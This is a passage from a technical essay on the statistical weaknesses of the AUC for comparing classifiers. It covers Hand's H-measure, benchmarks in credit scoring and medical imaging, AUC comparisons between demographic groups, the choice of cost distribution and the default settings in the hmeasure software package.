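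Hand's 2010 paper has a larger reversal. The data describe 846 women, 65 of whom had osteoporosis, and the aim was to develop a short questionnaire to screen for the disease. Hand fitted a logistic regression to each of the 511 possible combinations of nine variables. The correlation between AUC and H across these models was only 0.58. The model with the highest AUC (0.694) used eight variables and had an H of 0.062. The model with the highest H (0.084) used five variables and had an AUC of 0.645.

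The two ROC curves cross near the bottom left corner, though the first model's seems to dominate at first glance. That corner strongly affects H here. At equal costs, the best operating point is where the curve's slope is $\pi_0/\pi_1$, or 781/65 ≈ 12. The curves are this steep only near the corner, where the questionnaire would flag hardly anyone. The AUC puts its weight on other parts of the curves. The most common scores under the two models are the best thresholds for $c$ = 0.018 and $c$ = 0.034, values at which a missed case is about 55 times and 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

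Those costs seem more sensible than equal ones for a screening questionnaire, and Hand concedes that weighting missed cases more heavily is "not unreasonable". A clinic could well be right to choose the model with the higher AUC. But nobody chose the factors of 55 and 28, and there is no reason for them to differ between two questionnaires for the same disease.

The model with the highest H also leaves out age, a well-known risk factor for osteoporosis, so its top score may be partly due to chance. Hand warns that both measures overstate performance when calculated on the data used to fit the model, and picking the best of 511 models makes this worse.

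### A lender with funds for three loans

Small invented rankings make it easier to see how the worse classifier can have the higher AUC. In Baranovski's example of ten loan applicants, Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and Model B has 0.72.

Now suppose the lender can fund only three loans. Model A's top three are two repayers and a defaulter, and Model B's are all repayers. If a default costs 900 dollars and a repaid loan earns 100, the lender loses 700 dollars with Model A and makes 300 with Model B.

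The Youden index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, shows where Model A gets its lead:

| Loans made | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Model B is ahead by 0.4 at two and three loans, and Model A is ahead by 0.4 at five through eight. The AUC gives each number of loans a weight of 1/10, so Model A's AUC is 0.08 higher. But Model A is ahead only at numbers of loans that this lender can't make.

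This is a fault in the choice of measure, and it would remain even if the AUC used the same costs for every classifier. If the lender were unsure of the budget, the better model would depend on the range of budgets the lender thought possible. Model B has the higher average Youden index over budgets of two to four loans, 0.47 against 0.20, but the models tie over budgets of one to six.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, make a similar complaint about risk scores in courts, schools and child welfare. They give two pairs of ten-case rankings in which the classifier with the higher AUC is less accurate. In the first pair, the AUCs are 0.84 and 0.64, and the accuracies at a threshold of 0.5 are 60% and 80%. The accuracies differ only because of where the threshold falls, since moving it two cases down the first classifier's ranking raises that classifier's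 accuracy to 80% as well. In the second pair, the classifier with the higher AUC is less accurate even when each classifier uses its best threshold. The AUCs are 0.88 and 0.84, and the best possible accuracies are 80% and 90%.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that accuracy is a poor standard for judging the AUC because it treats both errors as equally bad. The second pair supports this, since a lender who considers defaults more than twice as bad as lost customers should choose the classifier with the higher AUC. They also argue that relying on any single number causes such problems, and that someone with one known threshold can use a measure at that threshold or a partial AUC around it. They favour considering nearby thresholds too, because data change between testing and use, so a model that works only at one exact threshold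 is risky.

This is a good answer for the three-loan lender, but not to Hand's objection. Accuracy may use the wrong costs, but it uses the same ones for every classifier. Baranovski's example also shows how the AUC fails to do this. For each number of loans, one can ask which cost proportions would make a lender stop exactly there:

| Loans made | Best under Model A when $c$ is | Best under Model B when $c$ is |
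|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 to 1 | never |
| 3 | never | 1/3 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | never |
| 7 | 0 to 0.5 | never |
| 9 | never | 0 to 1/3 |

No number of loans in the table is best under both models. A lender who has enough money and sets the threshold by costs would never make three loans with Model A, but with Model B three loans are best when costs are equal. The AUC still gives three loans a weight of 1/10 under both models.

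For lenders like this, the two models have equal minimum losses at $c$ = 0.5. Model A has the lower loss below that and Model B has the lower loss above it. At $c$ = 0.9, Model A's loss is 0.04 and Model B's is 0.02. Model B is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a bad loan is worse than a lost customer, despite its lower AUC. If every cost proportion were equally likely, Model A would have a slightly lower average loss, 0.063 against 0.067.

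### One classifier, two groups of people

The same problem arises when people use the AUC to check whether a classifier works equally well for two groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of mortgage applicants, found that the AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a commercial credit score, was 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for those with higher incomes. It was 7% lower for minority applicants. The makers of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, cited similar AUCs for Black and white defendants when the news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of racial bias.

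Baranovski points out that the groups have different score distributions, so their AUCs weight different thresholds, even though the classifier is the same. Suppose a lender uses one calibrated score in two regions, with 100 applicants in each:

| Region | Score | Applicants | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| North | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| South | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
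| South | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The lender can treat the two regions differently even though the AUC is 0.71 in both. If it approves everyone with a score above 0.7, nobody in the North gets a loan, while two-thirds of the repayers and a quarter of the defaulters in the South do. The AUC reflects thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6 in the North and between 0.4 and 0.8 in the South.

His remedy is to choose one weight for both groups. Suppose a case with score $s$ is acted on with probability $w(s)$, where $w(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises. Each group's measure is the average of $w$ over class 1 minus its average over class 0. This equals the average Youden index over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how much $w$ rises there. Because the scores are already on a common scale, the same $w$ gives each threshold the same weight in both groups.

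Baranovski thinks the natural choice for $w$ is the policy itself. For the lender with a threshold of 0.7, $w$ is 1 above 0.7 and 0 below it, and the result is 0 in the North and 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42 in the South. Another choice is the score distribution of the two groups combined, which gives 0.21 in both regions. This common weight makes the comparison consistent but doesn't determine which differences matter. Baranovski notes that the combined distribution depends on the mix of the groups, and leaves open whether it is a sensible default.

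A separate problem is that an AUC calculated within each group never compares a member of one group with a member of the other. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with higher scores for defendants less likely to reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white ones, so the model seemed slightly better for Black defendants. Across groups, however, a white defendant who did not reoffend had an 81% chance of scoring as safer than a Black defendant who committed a violent offence, while a Black defendant who did not reoffend had only a 60% chance of scoring as safer than a white defendant who did. A second method, trained to rank well, gave almost the same results.

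Lowering every score in one group by the same amount wouldn't change the order within that group, so its AUC would stay the same. Baranovski's measure would change if the shift moved people across the threshold. But it would then assess the policy as applied, since the same score would mean different risks in the two groups. *How Costly is Noise?* cites earlier evidence that the same commercial credit score can mean different risks in different groups. A lender that weighs costs the same way for both groups would need to recalibrate the score within each group before a common threshold represented the same risk in both.

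## How often does this change the ranking on real data?

Hand's examples with bank customers and osteoporosis questionnaires show that the AUC and his H-measure can rank classifiers in opposite orders on real data. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to score many classifiers on many data sets with both the AUC and a measure that applies the same costs to every classifier. The best studies of this kind are in credit scoring.

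### Forty-one classifiers on loan data

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compares 41 classifiers on eight credit data sets. The working-paper version (Lessmann, Seow and colleagues, 2023, the date of the online copy) covers seven data sets and reports how closely the performance measures agree. The data sets have between 690 and 150,000 cases, and between 4% and 67% of the borrowers are bad risks. The researchers split each data set in half at random, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this three to ten times and ranked the classifiers by accuracy, the AUC, the H-measure and the Brier score.

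To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if the rankings disagree on half of the pairs. They calculated it separately for 24 classifiers that are single models or ensembles of one type of model, and for 18 entries that are mostly ensembles that mix model types.

| Measures compared | First group | Second group |
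|---|---|---|
| AUC and H | 0.957 | 0.895 |
| AUC and accuracy | 0.913 | 0.686 |
| AUC and Brier score | 0.341 | 0.538 |
| H and Brier score | 0.341 | 0.538 |

The AUC and H disagree about only 6 of the 276 pairs of classifiers in the first group and 8 of the 153 in the second. In the first group, the two classifiers in each of the six pairs are next to each other in the AUC ranking. A random forest has the best average rank on all four measures in the first group, and an ensemble called HCES-Bag has the best on all four in the second. Lessmann and colleagues conclude that it is safe to keep using the AUC to compare scorecards, although they see little reason to when a sounder measure is available.

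The choice of measure does affect how strong the evidence for the winner looks. By AUC, HCES-Bag is significantly better than all 17 of its rivals, but by H it is not significantly better than six of them. In the first group, however, the random forest differs significantly from both a neural network and boosted decision trees by H, at the 5% level, but from neither by AUC.

This is good evidence that the fault rarely matters in broad benchmarks, but there are two reasons not to extend it to every comparison. The first is that the classifiers in these benchmarks differ a lot in quality. On the largest data set, the AUCs in the first group run from 0.50 to 0.86, and any reasonable measure will put most pairs of them in the same order. Two versions of one bank scorecard are harder to rank. Hand's 511 osteoporosis models are closer to that situation, and the correlation between their AUC and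 H values was only 0.58.

The second reason is that H uses a preset cost distribution, which may not match the lender's. For example, a ranking that agrees with H could still be wrong for the UK bank whose experts Adams and Hand consulted.

### A benchmark from 2026

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 classifiers on 14 data sets of loan defaults. Several of the classifiers are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on large collections of tables, many of them synthetic. These models can make predictions for a new table without retraining. The study's primary measure is the AUC. It doesn't report H, but one of the twelve measures in its table applies the same costs to every classifier and uses the best threshold.

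That measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate at any threshold. In other words, it is the highest Youden index a classifier can reach. To see what costs it assumes, set the cost proportion $c$ equal to $\pi_1$ in the misclassification loss. With $x$ for the false positive rate and $R$ for the true positive rate, the loss becomes

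$$\pi_1 \pi_0\, x + \pi_0 \pi_1\,(1 - R) = \pi_0 \pi_1\,\big(1 - (R - x)\big),$$

so the minimum loss at $c = \pi_1$ is $\pi_0\pi_1(1 - \text{KS})$. If 10% of applicants default, this is the loss of a lender who thinks a bad loan is nine times as bad as a lost customer. The cost proportion depends on the population, so it is the same for every classifier tested on one data set.

In the published averages, AUC and KS order 25 of the 528 pairs of classifiers (5%) differently. As in the older benchmark, the reversed pairs are all nearly tied, differing by at most 0.0042 in AUC. The top five classifiers come in the same order on both measures. These averages cover 14 data sets, though, and can hide reversals on individual ones.

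The Brier score disagrees with the AUC about 97 pairs, or 18%. Three classifiers account for 59 of those pairs, and the largest drop is that of TabICL, one of the foundation models:

| | AUC | Rank by AUC | Rank by KS | Rank by Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TabICL | 0.753 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| CatBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.750 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

TabICL ranks cases well, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated. When Baesens and colleagues set each classifier's threshold on separate validation data, TabICL came seventh by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that belong to class 1) with the true positive rate. A lender who tuned the threshold this way would find TabICL competitive, but one who took its scores as default probabilities would not. The drop to 30th therefore comes mostly from miscalibration, whereas Hand's objection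 would hold even if every classifier were perfectly calibrated.

*RadSight* reports the average AUC of ten AI models at detecting 82 diseases in medical images, along with their sensitivity (true positive rate) and specificity at the threshold with the highest Youden index. Ranking the models by sensitivity plus specificity orders all but one of the 45 pairs the same way as the AUC. The exception is MedGemma and Lingshu. MedGemma has higher sensitivity (67.2% against 66.2%) and specificity (55.4% against 54.8%), but a lower AUC (61.37% against 61.40%). Someone who used those thresholds should prefer MedGemma, though the two models are so close that chance could explain the reversal.

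### Why the rankings agree so often

Part of the agreement has a mathematical explanation, which rests on the symmetry between calibrated classifiers such as X and Y (AUCs 0.80 and 0.79): each has a loss of 0.071 under the other's implied costs. Now let a lender apply one cost distribution to both, taking half of its weight from X's implied distribution and half from Y's:

| | Under X's implied costs | Under Y's implied costs | Under the equal mix |
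|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, X | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.0855 |
| Loss, Y | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.0880 |

The 0.071 appears in both rows and cancels, so the gap under the equal mix is half the difference between 0.100 and 0.105. In general, the gap under the equal mix is $\pi_0\pi_1$ times the difference in AUC. The AUC therefore ranks any two calibrated classifiers as a single cost distribution would, and that distribution is the equal mix of the two they imply.

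This weakens Hand's objection when there are only two candidates, and it explains why reversals are rare. For a reversal, the lender's own cost distribution has to differ from the mix by enough to outweigh the difference in AUC, which is unlikely if that difference is large. But the objection still applies, because nobody chose the mix and it changes when one of the candidates changes. A lender who treats all cost proportions as equally likely should still buy Y.

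### Berrar's test of robustness to noise

Some researchers defend the AUC as steady. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise*, Berrar (2014) tested how often different measures rank the worse of two classifiers higher when the data contain errors.

In the first set of experiments, Berrar generated 100 cases with random scores between 0 and 1 and put those scoring at least 0.5 in class 1. Replacing ten of the scores with new random numbers gave a classifier, C1, with an expected accuracy of 95%. Replacing ten more gave C2, with an expected accuracy of 90%. Berrar then added noise, generated both classifiers 10,000 times at each noise level, and counted how often each measure rated C2 above C1, with ties counted as half.

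When Berrar scrambled class labels, H and KS led to slightly fewer mistakes than the AUC until about 70% of the labels were affected. When the noise was in the scores, the AUC did best and KS did worst. Deleting class 1 cases made little difference to any of the three until about 80% were gone.

The second set of experiments used ten public data sets. C1 was now a naive Bayes classifier, and C2 was the same classifier with 10% of its scores replaced by random numbers. Berrar corrupted either 10% of the class labels or 10% of the values of each input variable, in the whole data set or only in the training part, and ran each experiment 1,000 times. Averaged over the ten data sets, the measures chose C2 this often:

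| Where the noise was | AUC | AUCH | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, all data | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Labels, training data only | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Input variables, all data | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Input variables, training data only | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

Berrar concludes that the AUC was the most robust of the established measures overall, though a new measure that Berrar proposed, an average of the Youden index over thresholds, did slightly better. The differences are small and vary a lot between data sets. With label noise in the training data, H ranked the worse classifier higher 10.9% of the time on one data set, compared with 3.3% for the AUC. On another data set, the AUC was wrong 1.4% of the time and H 0.2%.

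The AUCH falls between the other two in every row. H is also based on the convex hull, which tends to overstate a classifier's performance in small samples, and this may account for part of H's disadvantage. Berrar speculates that another reason is that real classifiers give many scores near 0 and 1.

These experiments test robustness to noise, which is different from soundness of comparison. C2 is a copy of C1 with some of its scores replaced at random. If 10% are replaced, C2's true and false positive rates at any threshold are, apart from chance variation, 90% of C1's plus 10% of a random guesser's. Each point on C2's ROC curve therefore lies between a point on C1's curve and a point on the diagonal, which puts it on or below C1's convex hull. C1 is at least as good as C2 whatever the costs, so the experiments don't cover comparisons in which the better classifier depends on the costs.

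With a large enough test set, the AUC would rank X above Y every time, and a lender with uniform costs who relied on it would always make the more expensive choice.

If H and the AUC usually agree in the long run, a researcher with a small test set, say 100 cases, might pick the better classifier more often by using the AUC, because it is less noisy. This is a reasonable argument for the AUC only if the researcher has grounds for thinking that its weights are close to the right ones. Berrar also warns against dismissing the arguments of Hilden and Hand lightly, and notes that a 2013 study by Parker recommended H. Parker judged each measure by how far it agreed with the others, not by its robustness to noise.

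### Other reasons why an AUC ranking can mislead

Several other problems can make an AUC ranking misleading, and a measure with fixed costs would not necessarily solve them.

Sampling error is the most common reason a ranking is unreliable. In the 2026 benchmark, TabPFN-3 has an average AUC of 0.764 and the next model, TabICLv2, has 0.760. Baesens and colleagues treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their AUCs differ by less than 0.01, and they estimate a 76% chance that these two are equivalent. When they tested all 528 pairs of classifiers, correcting for multiple comparisons, they found significant differences in only 61, nearly all between a leading method and one of the weakest. The order of the classifiers in between is largely uncertain, whichever measure is used to rank them.

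Miscalibration is another, and it can be severe even in the best model. TabPFN-3 has the highest AUC and the lowest Brier score in the benchmark, yet its average predicted default rate is too low on all 14 data sets. A bank that used the scores to set its capital would hold too little. Rebalancing the training data can also cause miscalibration. *Predicting credit default probabilities using machine learning techniques* (2019) covers 23 classifiers and several rebalancing methods, some of which make defaulters half of the training cases. In one of its data sets, only 7% of borrowers default. A well-fitted model trained on a balanced version of that data would give a borrower with a true risk of 7% a score of about 50%. Correcting the scores afterwards would not change the AUC.

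Rare classes cause a third problem, since the AUC doesn't depend on the class proportions. Suppose one card transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a yes-or-no detector catches 80% of the frauds and flags 5% of the honest transactions. Its AUC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.05)/2 = 0.875, but in a million transactions it would catch 800 frauds and raise 49,950 false alarms, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. A bank can use only the far left of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is a fraction of a percent, and that part contributes almost nothing to the area.

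Researchers who study rare classes often report average precision alongside the AUC. It averages precision over different true positive rates. In the 2026 benchmark, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier have almost the same AUC (0.715 and 0.714). Their average precision, rescaled so that random ranking scores 0, is 0.268 and 0.291. Average precision adds useful information about the top of the ranking, but it doesn't answer Hand's objection. According to Berrar, Parker extended Hand's analysis and showed that average precision is incoherent in a similar way.

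### One constant that scores 0.715

Pooling cases from dissimilar groups can raise the AUC of a predictor with no useful information. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) give an example in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, where they try to predict how hard a task will be for AI agents (language models with software that lets them act) before paying to run the agents on it. Their data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents.

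An earlier study had evaluated such predictions by AUC. The score for each attempt is the agent's estimated ability $\theta$ minus the task's predicted difficulty $\hat\beta$, and the AUC is the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one. Suppose a predictor gives every task the same difficulty. The difficulties cancel, and the AUC becomes

$$P(\theta_a > \theta_{a'}),$$

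where $a$ is the agent in the successful attempt and $a'$ the agent in the failed one. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so this is well above 0.5 even though the predictor has no information about the tasks.

| Predicted difficulty | AUC | Share of task pairs ordered correctly within a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the agents' actual results | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average difficulty of the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
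| The same constant for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Actual difficulties, shuffled at random | 0.610 | 50% |

The two predictors with 0% give every task in a benchmark the same difficulty, so they order no pairs of tasks. Someone building a benchmark needs that order to choose tasks. The constant also has a higher AUC than the shuffled difficulties, because random differences between tasks obscure the differences between agents.

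This fault is separate from the one Hand identified. A Brier score over the same pooled attempts would also reward the constant predictor for the agents' abilities, even though it weights costs the same way for every predictor. Krsteski and Meyer avoid the fault by standardising the difficulties within each benchmark and measuring how well the predicted order matches the actual one. Their best predictor has a rank correlation of 0.40 when trained on tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark it hasn't seen.

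### How researchers use the AUC now

Hand and Anagnostopoulos's estimate of more than 6,000 papers a year dates from 2013, and the AUC is still a standard measure. Lenders have an institutional reason to use it, since the Basel II accord on bank capital mentions it, as Lessmann and colleagues note. Lessmann and colleagues also reviewed earlier credit-scoring studies for their benchmark and found none that used H or the Brier score.

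Some newer credit studies report H next to the AUC. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025), which compares texts written by people with versions refined by generative AI, reports the AUC, KS, H and the area under the precision–recall curve. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), which adds climate and text data to default prediction, reports the AUC, KS and H. Both cite Hand's objection to the AUC as their reason for including H. The 2026 paper prefers measures like these to accuracy at one threshold, which may not reflect a model's overall performance and depends on a threshold that researchers can choose arbitrarily.

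Other work often presents the AUC without this warning. Baesens and colleagues describe it and related measures of ranking as the quantities of primary interest in credit scoring. Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025) include it in *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, a survey of measures whose values lie in a fixed interval, which they say allows consistent comparisons between models. A fixed interval makes values easy to read, but it doesn't ensure that two classifiers with an AUC of 0.8 were evaluated under the same costs.

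### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of letting the costs vary with the classifier. Rankings by AUC and H can differ for three reasons: H ignores dents in the ROC curve, the AUC's weights change from classifier to classifier, and H's preset distribution emphasizes different costs from those the AUC typically implies. These effects could partly cancel, so a correlation of 0.957 doesn't show that each is small.

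An experiment could separate them by scoring a large set of classifiers four times on each data set. Researchers would first recalibrate every classifier on separate data, and then rank the classifiers by:

1. the AUC;
2. the expected minimum loss under each classifier's own implied costs, which gives the same order as the AUCH;
3. the expected minimum loss under the average of all the implied distributions, used for every classifier;
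4. the expected minimum loss under a cost distribution that lenders or doctors supplied before seeing any scores.

Differences between the first two rankings would come from dents in the ROC curves. Differences between the second and third would come from the fault Hand identified, because averaging the distributions keeps their typical shape and removes only the variation between classifiers. Differences between the third and fourth would show how much it matters that the AUC's typical costs aren't the user's. The average has to cover the whole set of classifiers, because averaging the two distributions equally within each pair would always reproduce the AUC's order.

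The experiment would also need fresh test data to check that the reversals are not due to chance. The most useful result would be the extra loss, in money or missed diagnoses, from choosing the classifier with the highest AUC. Counting reversals would not be enough, because a reversal between two nearly identical classifiers makes almost no difference to the user. The experiment should include sets of similar models, whose ROC curves tend to cross, as well as broad benchmarks.

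## Which measures weigh costs the same way for every classifier?

Like the AUC, Hand's remedy averages the minimum loss over cost proportions, but it fixes the cost distribution before anyone looks at the scores. Any fixed distribution meets his objection. Choosing one is difficult, and most of the measures below differ mainly in that choice.

### The H-measure

Let $w(c)$ be a cost distribution that is the same for every classifier, and let $L$ be a classifier's expected minimum loss under it. The size of $L$ depends on the class proportions and on $w$, which makes it hard to read, so Hand rescales it:

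$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the expected minimum loss of a useless classifier, one whose scores have the same distribution in both classes. Its user can do no better than treat everyone alike. Assigning everyone to class 1 costs $c\,\pi_0$ per case, and assigning everyone to class 0 costs $(1 - c)\,\pi_1$. Class 1 is the cheaper choice when $c$ is below $\pi_1$, so

$$L_{\max} = \pi_0 \int_0^{\pi_1} c\,w(c)\,dc + \pi_1 \int_{\pi_1}^1 (1 - c)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

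H is the share of a useless classifier's loss that the classifier removes. It is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one, and an H of 0.4 means that the user expects to lose 40% less than with no classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos describe the benchmark as a classifier that assigns cases at random, but the benchmark in the formula is harder to beat. At each $c$, it puts every case in the same class, whichever gives the lower loss, and so loses less than tossing a coin for each case.

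### Computing H for classifiers X and Y

Hand's algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the cases by score and plot the ROC curve, with a diagonal step for each tie.
2. Replace the curve with its convex hull.
3. For each straight piece of the hull, find the cost proportion at which its two ends have the same loss, which is the share of class 1 among the cases between them. Each corner of the hull is the best operating point for all $c$ between the values of the two pieces that meet there.
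4. Integrate the loss at each corner over its own range of $c$, and add up the results.

If corner $i$ has false positive rate $x_i$ and true positive rate $R_i$, and is best for $c$ between $a_i$ and $b_i$, the sum is

$$L = \sum_i \left\{ \pi_0\, x_i \int_{a_i}^{b_i} c\,w(c)\,dc + \pi_1 (1 - R_i) \int_{a_i}^{b_i} (1 - c)\,w(c)\,dc \right\}.$$

Hand uses a Beta distribution for $w$, with density proportional to $c^{\alpha - 1}(1 - c)^{\beta - 1}$. Statistical software has the cumulative Beta distribution built in, so the integrals are easy to compute. The first integral is $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$ times the probability that a Beta($\alpha + 1, \beta$) variable falls between $a_i$ and $b_i$. The second is $\beta/(\alpha + \beta)$ times the same probability for a Beta($\alpha, \beta + 1$) variable.

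His original default is Beta(2,2), with density $6c(1 - c)$. It peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at both ends. Classifiers X and Y, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.79 on a population with equal classes, each have only three corners, so the sum is short:

| Policy | Best under X when $c$ is | Contribution to $L$ | Best under Y when $c$ is | Contribution to $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 to 0.2 | 0.0068 | 0 only | 0 |
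| Approve the high-scoring group | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0792 | 0 to 0.704 | 0.0692 |
| Approve no one | 0.8 to 1 | 0.0068 | 0.704 to 1 | 0.0201 |
| Total | | 0.0928 | | 0.0893 |

A useless classifier has an expected loss of 0.1563 under the same weights. H is therefore 1 − 0.0928/0.1563 = 0.406 for X and 1 − 0.0893/0.1563 = 0.428 for Y. Y has the higher H, although X has the higher AUC.

Running time is no reason to prefer the AUC over the H-measure. Tatti (2021), in *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time*, notes that computing either one takes time proportional to the number of cases once the scores are sorted. He also gives a way to update the H-measure as new cases arrive without recomputing it from scratch, which helps when monitoring a classifier in use.

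### Which cost distribution?

Hand rejected the uniform distribution, the simplest choice, because it treats extreme values of $c$ as no less likely than moderate ones, and few real problems are like that. If one error costs nothing, as at $c$ = 0 or 1, the best policy is to put everyone in the same class, so there is hardly a classification problem.

Beta(2,2) is only a fallback. Hand asks researchers who know something about the costs to choose their own distribution, and to report the default as well so that others can compare results. For someone who thinks false positives are the more serious error he suggests Beta(4,2), which peaks at $c$ = 0.75, and for the opposite view Beta(2,4), which peaks at 0.25. The choice matters a good deal for X and Y:

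| Cost distribution | H, X | H, Y | Higher H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.360 | 0.408 | Y |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.406 | 0.428 | Y |
| Beta(2,4), lost customers worse | 0.382 | 0.529 | Y |
| Beta(4,2), bad loans worse | 0.382 | 0.305 | X |

Flach and colleagues object that Beta(2,2) is arbitrary, and Hand admits this. The table supports their objection, since a lender who worries mainly about bad loans would choose the wrong classifier by relying on this default. That is a reason to choose the distribution carefully, but not to return to the AUC, because anyone who disagrees with H's weights can see and change them.

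*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* gives a recipe for people who have a best guess $\tilde c$ but do not want to pick two Beta parameters. They set

$$\alpha = (k - 2)\,\tilde c + 1, \qquad \beta = (k - 2)(1 - \tilde c) + 1,$$

which puts the peak at $\tilde c$. A larger $k$ expresses more confidence in the guess. The bank experts whom Adams and Hand consulted thought a bad loan most likely 9 times as serious as a lost customer, which means $\tilde c$ = 0.9. With $k$ = 12 the recipe gives Beta(10,2), and H falls to 0.17 for X and 0.07 for Y. All of this comes from the third of the weight that lies below $c$ = 0.8. The experts' whole range, from 5 to 10 times, lies above 0.8, where neither classifier is better than refusing everyone. A bank that took the range literally would give both an H of zero.

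### The change of default

The same note replaced Beta(2,2) as the standard. Researchers had written to Hand and Anagnostopoulos about very unbalanced problems, one with a $\pi_1$ of 0.024 and another with 0.00032. When one class is that rare, people seldom think the two errors are equally bad. A bank may need only a phone call to check a legitimate card payment, while missing a fraud can cost it thousands of dollars. If the errors were equally bad, the bank would lose very little by treating every payment as honest.

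Hand and Anagnostopoulos took their new default from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is a linear function of the minimum loss at the single value $c = \pi_1$. They wanted a distribution that peaks there. Beta(2, 1/$\pi_1$) does so, but it gives a different answer if the researcher swaps the labels of the two classes. They therefore chose

$$\text{Beta}(\pi_1 + 1,\ \pi_0 + 1),$$

which is the recipe above with $\tilde c = \pi_1$ and $k$ = 3. Swapping the labels turns this distribution into its mirror image, as it should.

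When the classes are balanced ($\pi_0 = \pi_1$ = 1/2), the new default reduces to Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is flatter than the Beta(2,2) given in the note's conclusion. Beta(2, 1/$\pi_1$), the version rejected in the note, does reduce to Beta(2,2). The error makes little difference to X and Y, whose H-values under Beta(1.5, 1.5) are 0.386 and 0.419.

The rejected version is also still in the software. Hand and Anagnostopoulos maintain an R package called hmeasure. According to its help page, R Documentation's *HMeasure*, a user can enter a severity ratio, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. If the user enters nothing, the package sets the ratio to $\pi_1/\pi_0$. In *library metrics*, a source file in the package, this setting produces Beta(2, 1/$\pi_1$). The code uses Beta($\pi_1 + 1$, $\pi_0 + 1$) only if the user enters a negative ratio, which makes no sense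 as a ratio of costs and isn't mentioned on the help page.

For rare classes, this discrepancy is enormous. Take the earlier fraud detector, which catches 80% of frauds and flags 5% of honest payments, when one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent:

| Cost distribution | Weight on $c$ below 0.016 | H |
|---|---|---|
| Published default, Beta(1.001, 1.999) | 3% | 0.02 |
| Software default, Beta(2, 1000) | almost all | 0.67 |
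| Software default with the class labels swapped | 3% | 0.02 |

Only about 1.6% of the detector's alarms are real frauds, so it is useful only to a bank with $c$ below 0.016, meaning one that considers a missed fraud more than about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. The published default distribution peaks at 0.001 but is so spread out that little of its weight falls below 0.016. A quarter of its weight is above $c$ = 0.5, where blocking an honest payment is worse than missing a fraud. That contradicts the example Hand and Anagnostopoulos used to argue for it. The software's default fits their example better, but it depends on which class the user calls class 1.

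Setting the severity ratio explicitly helps, though the package still uses $\alpha$ = 2. A lender who enters a ratio of 9 gets Beta(2, 1.11), which peaks at 0.9 but has 28% of its weight below 0.5. A published H is hard to interpret or compare with another unless the researcher reports both Beta parameters.

Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams (2024) give a more ordinary example in *Measuring classification performance*, a guide to the package. They trained two classifiers to detect diabetes and tested them on 221 women, 74 of whom had the disease. At a threshold of 0.5, linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method, made 49 errors and a nearest-neighbour classifier made 50. H was 0.480 for the linear method and 0.371 for nearest neighbours, or 0.440 and 0.346 when they moved the peak of the cost distribution to equal costs. The error rates are nearly equal because the ROC curves are close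 together around that threshold. The linear method is clearly better further along the curve, and H covers that part too.

### Class proportions

H depends on the class proportions, unlike the AUC. Hand calls this necessary because H measures loss, and the loss from false positives depends on how many class 0 cases there are. Flach and colleagues disagree, because a similar measure can use the skew $z$, which combines the costs with the class proportions in one number, and so doesn't need the proportions separately. In their example of twelve cases, the average loss is 0.073 if $c$ has a Beta(2,2) distribution and 0.090 if $z$ does.

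Someone who knows the population and has beliefs about costs should put the distribution on $c$, because their view of how bad a missed fraud is shouldn't change when the number of frauds does. Someone who knows neither the population nor the costs may find it easier to think about $z$.

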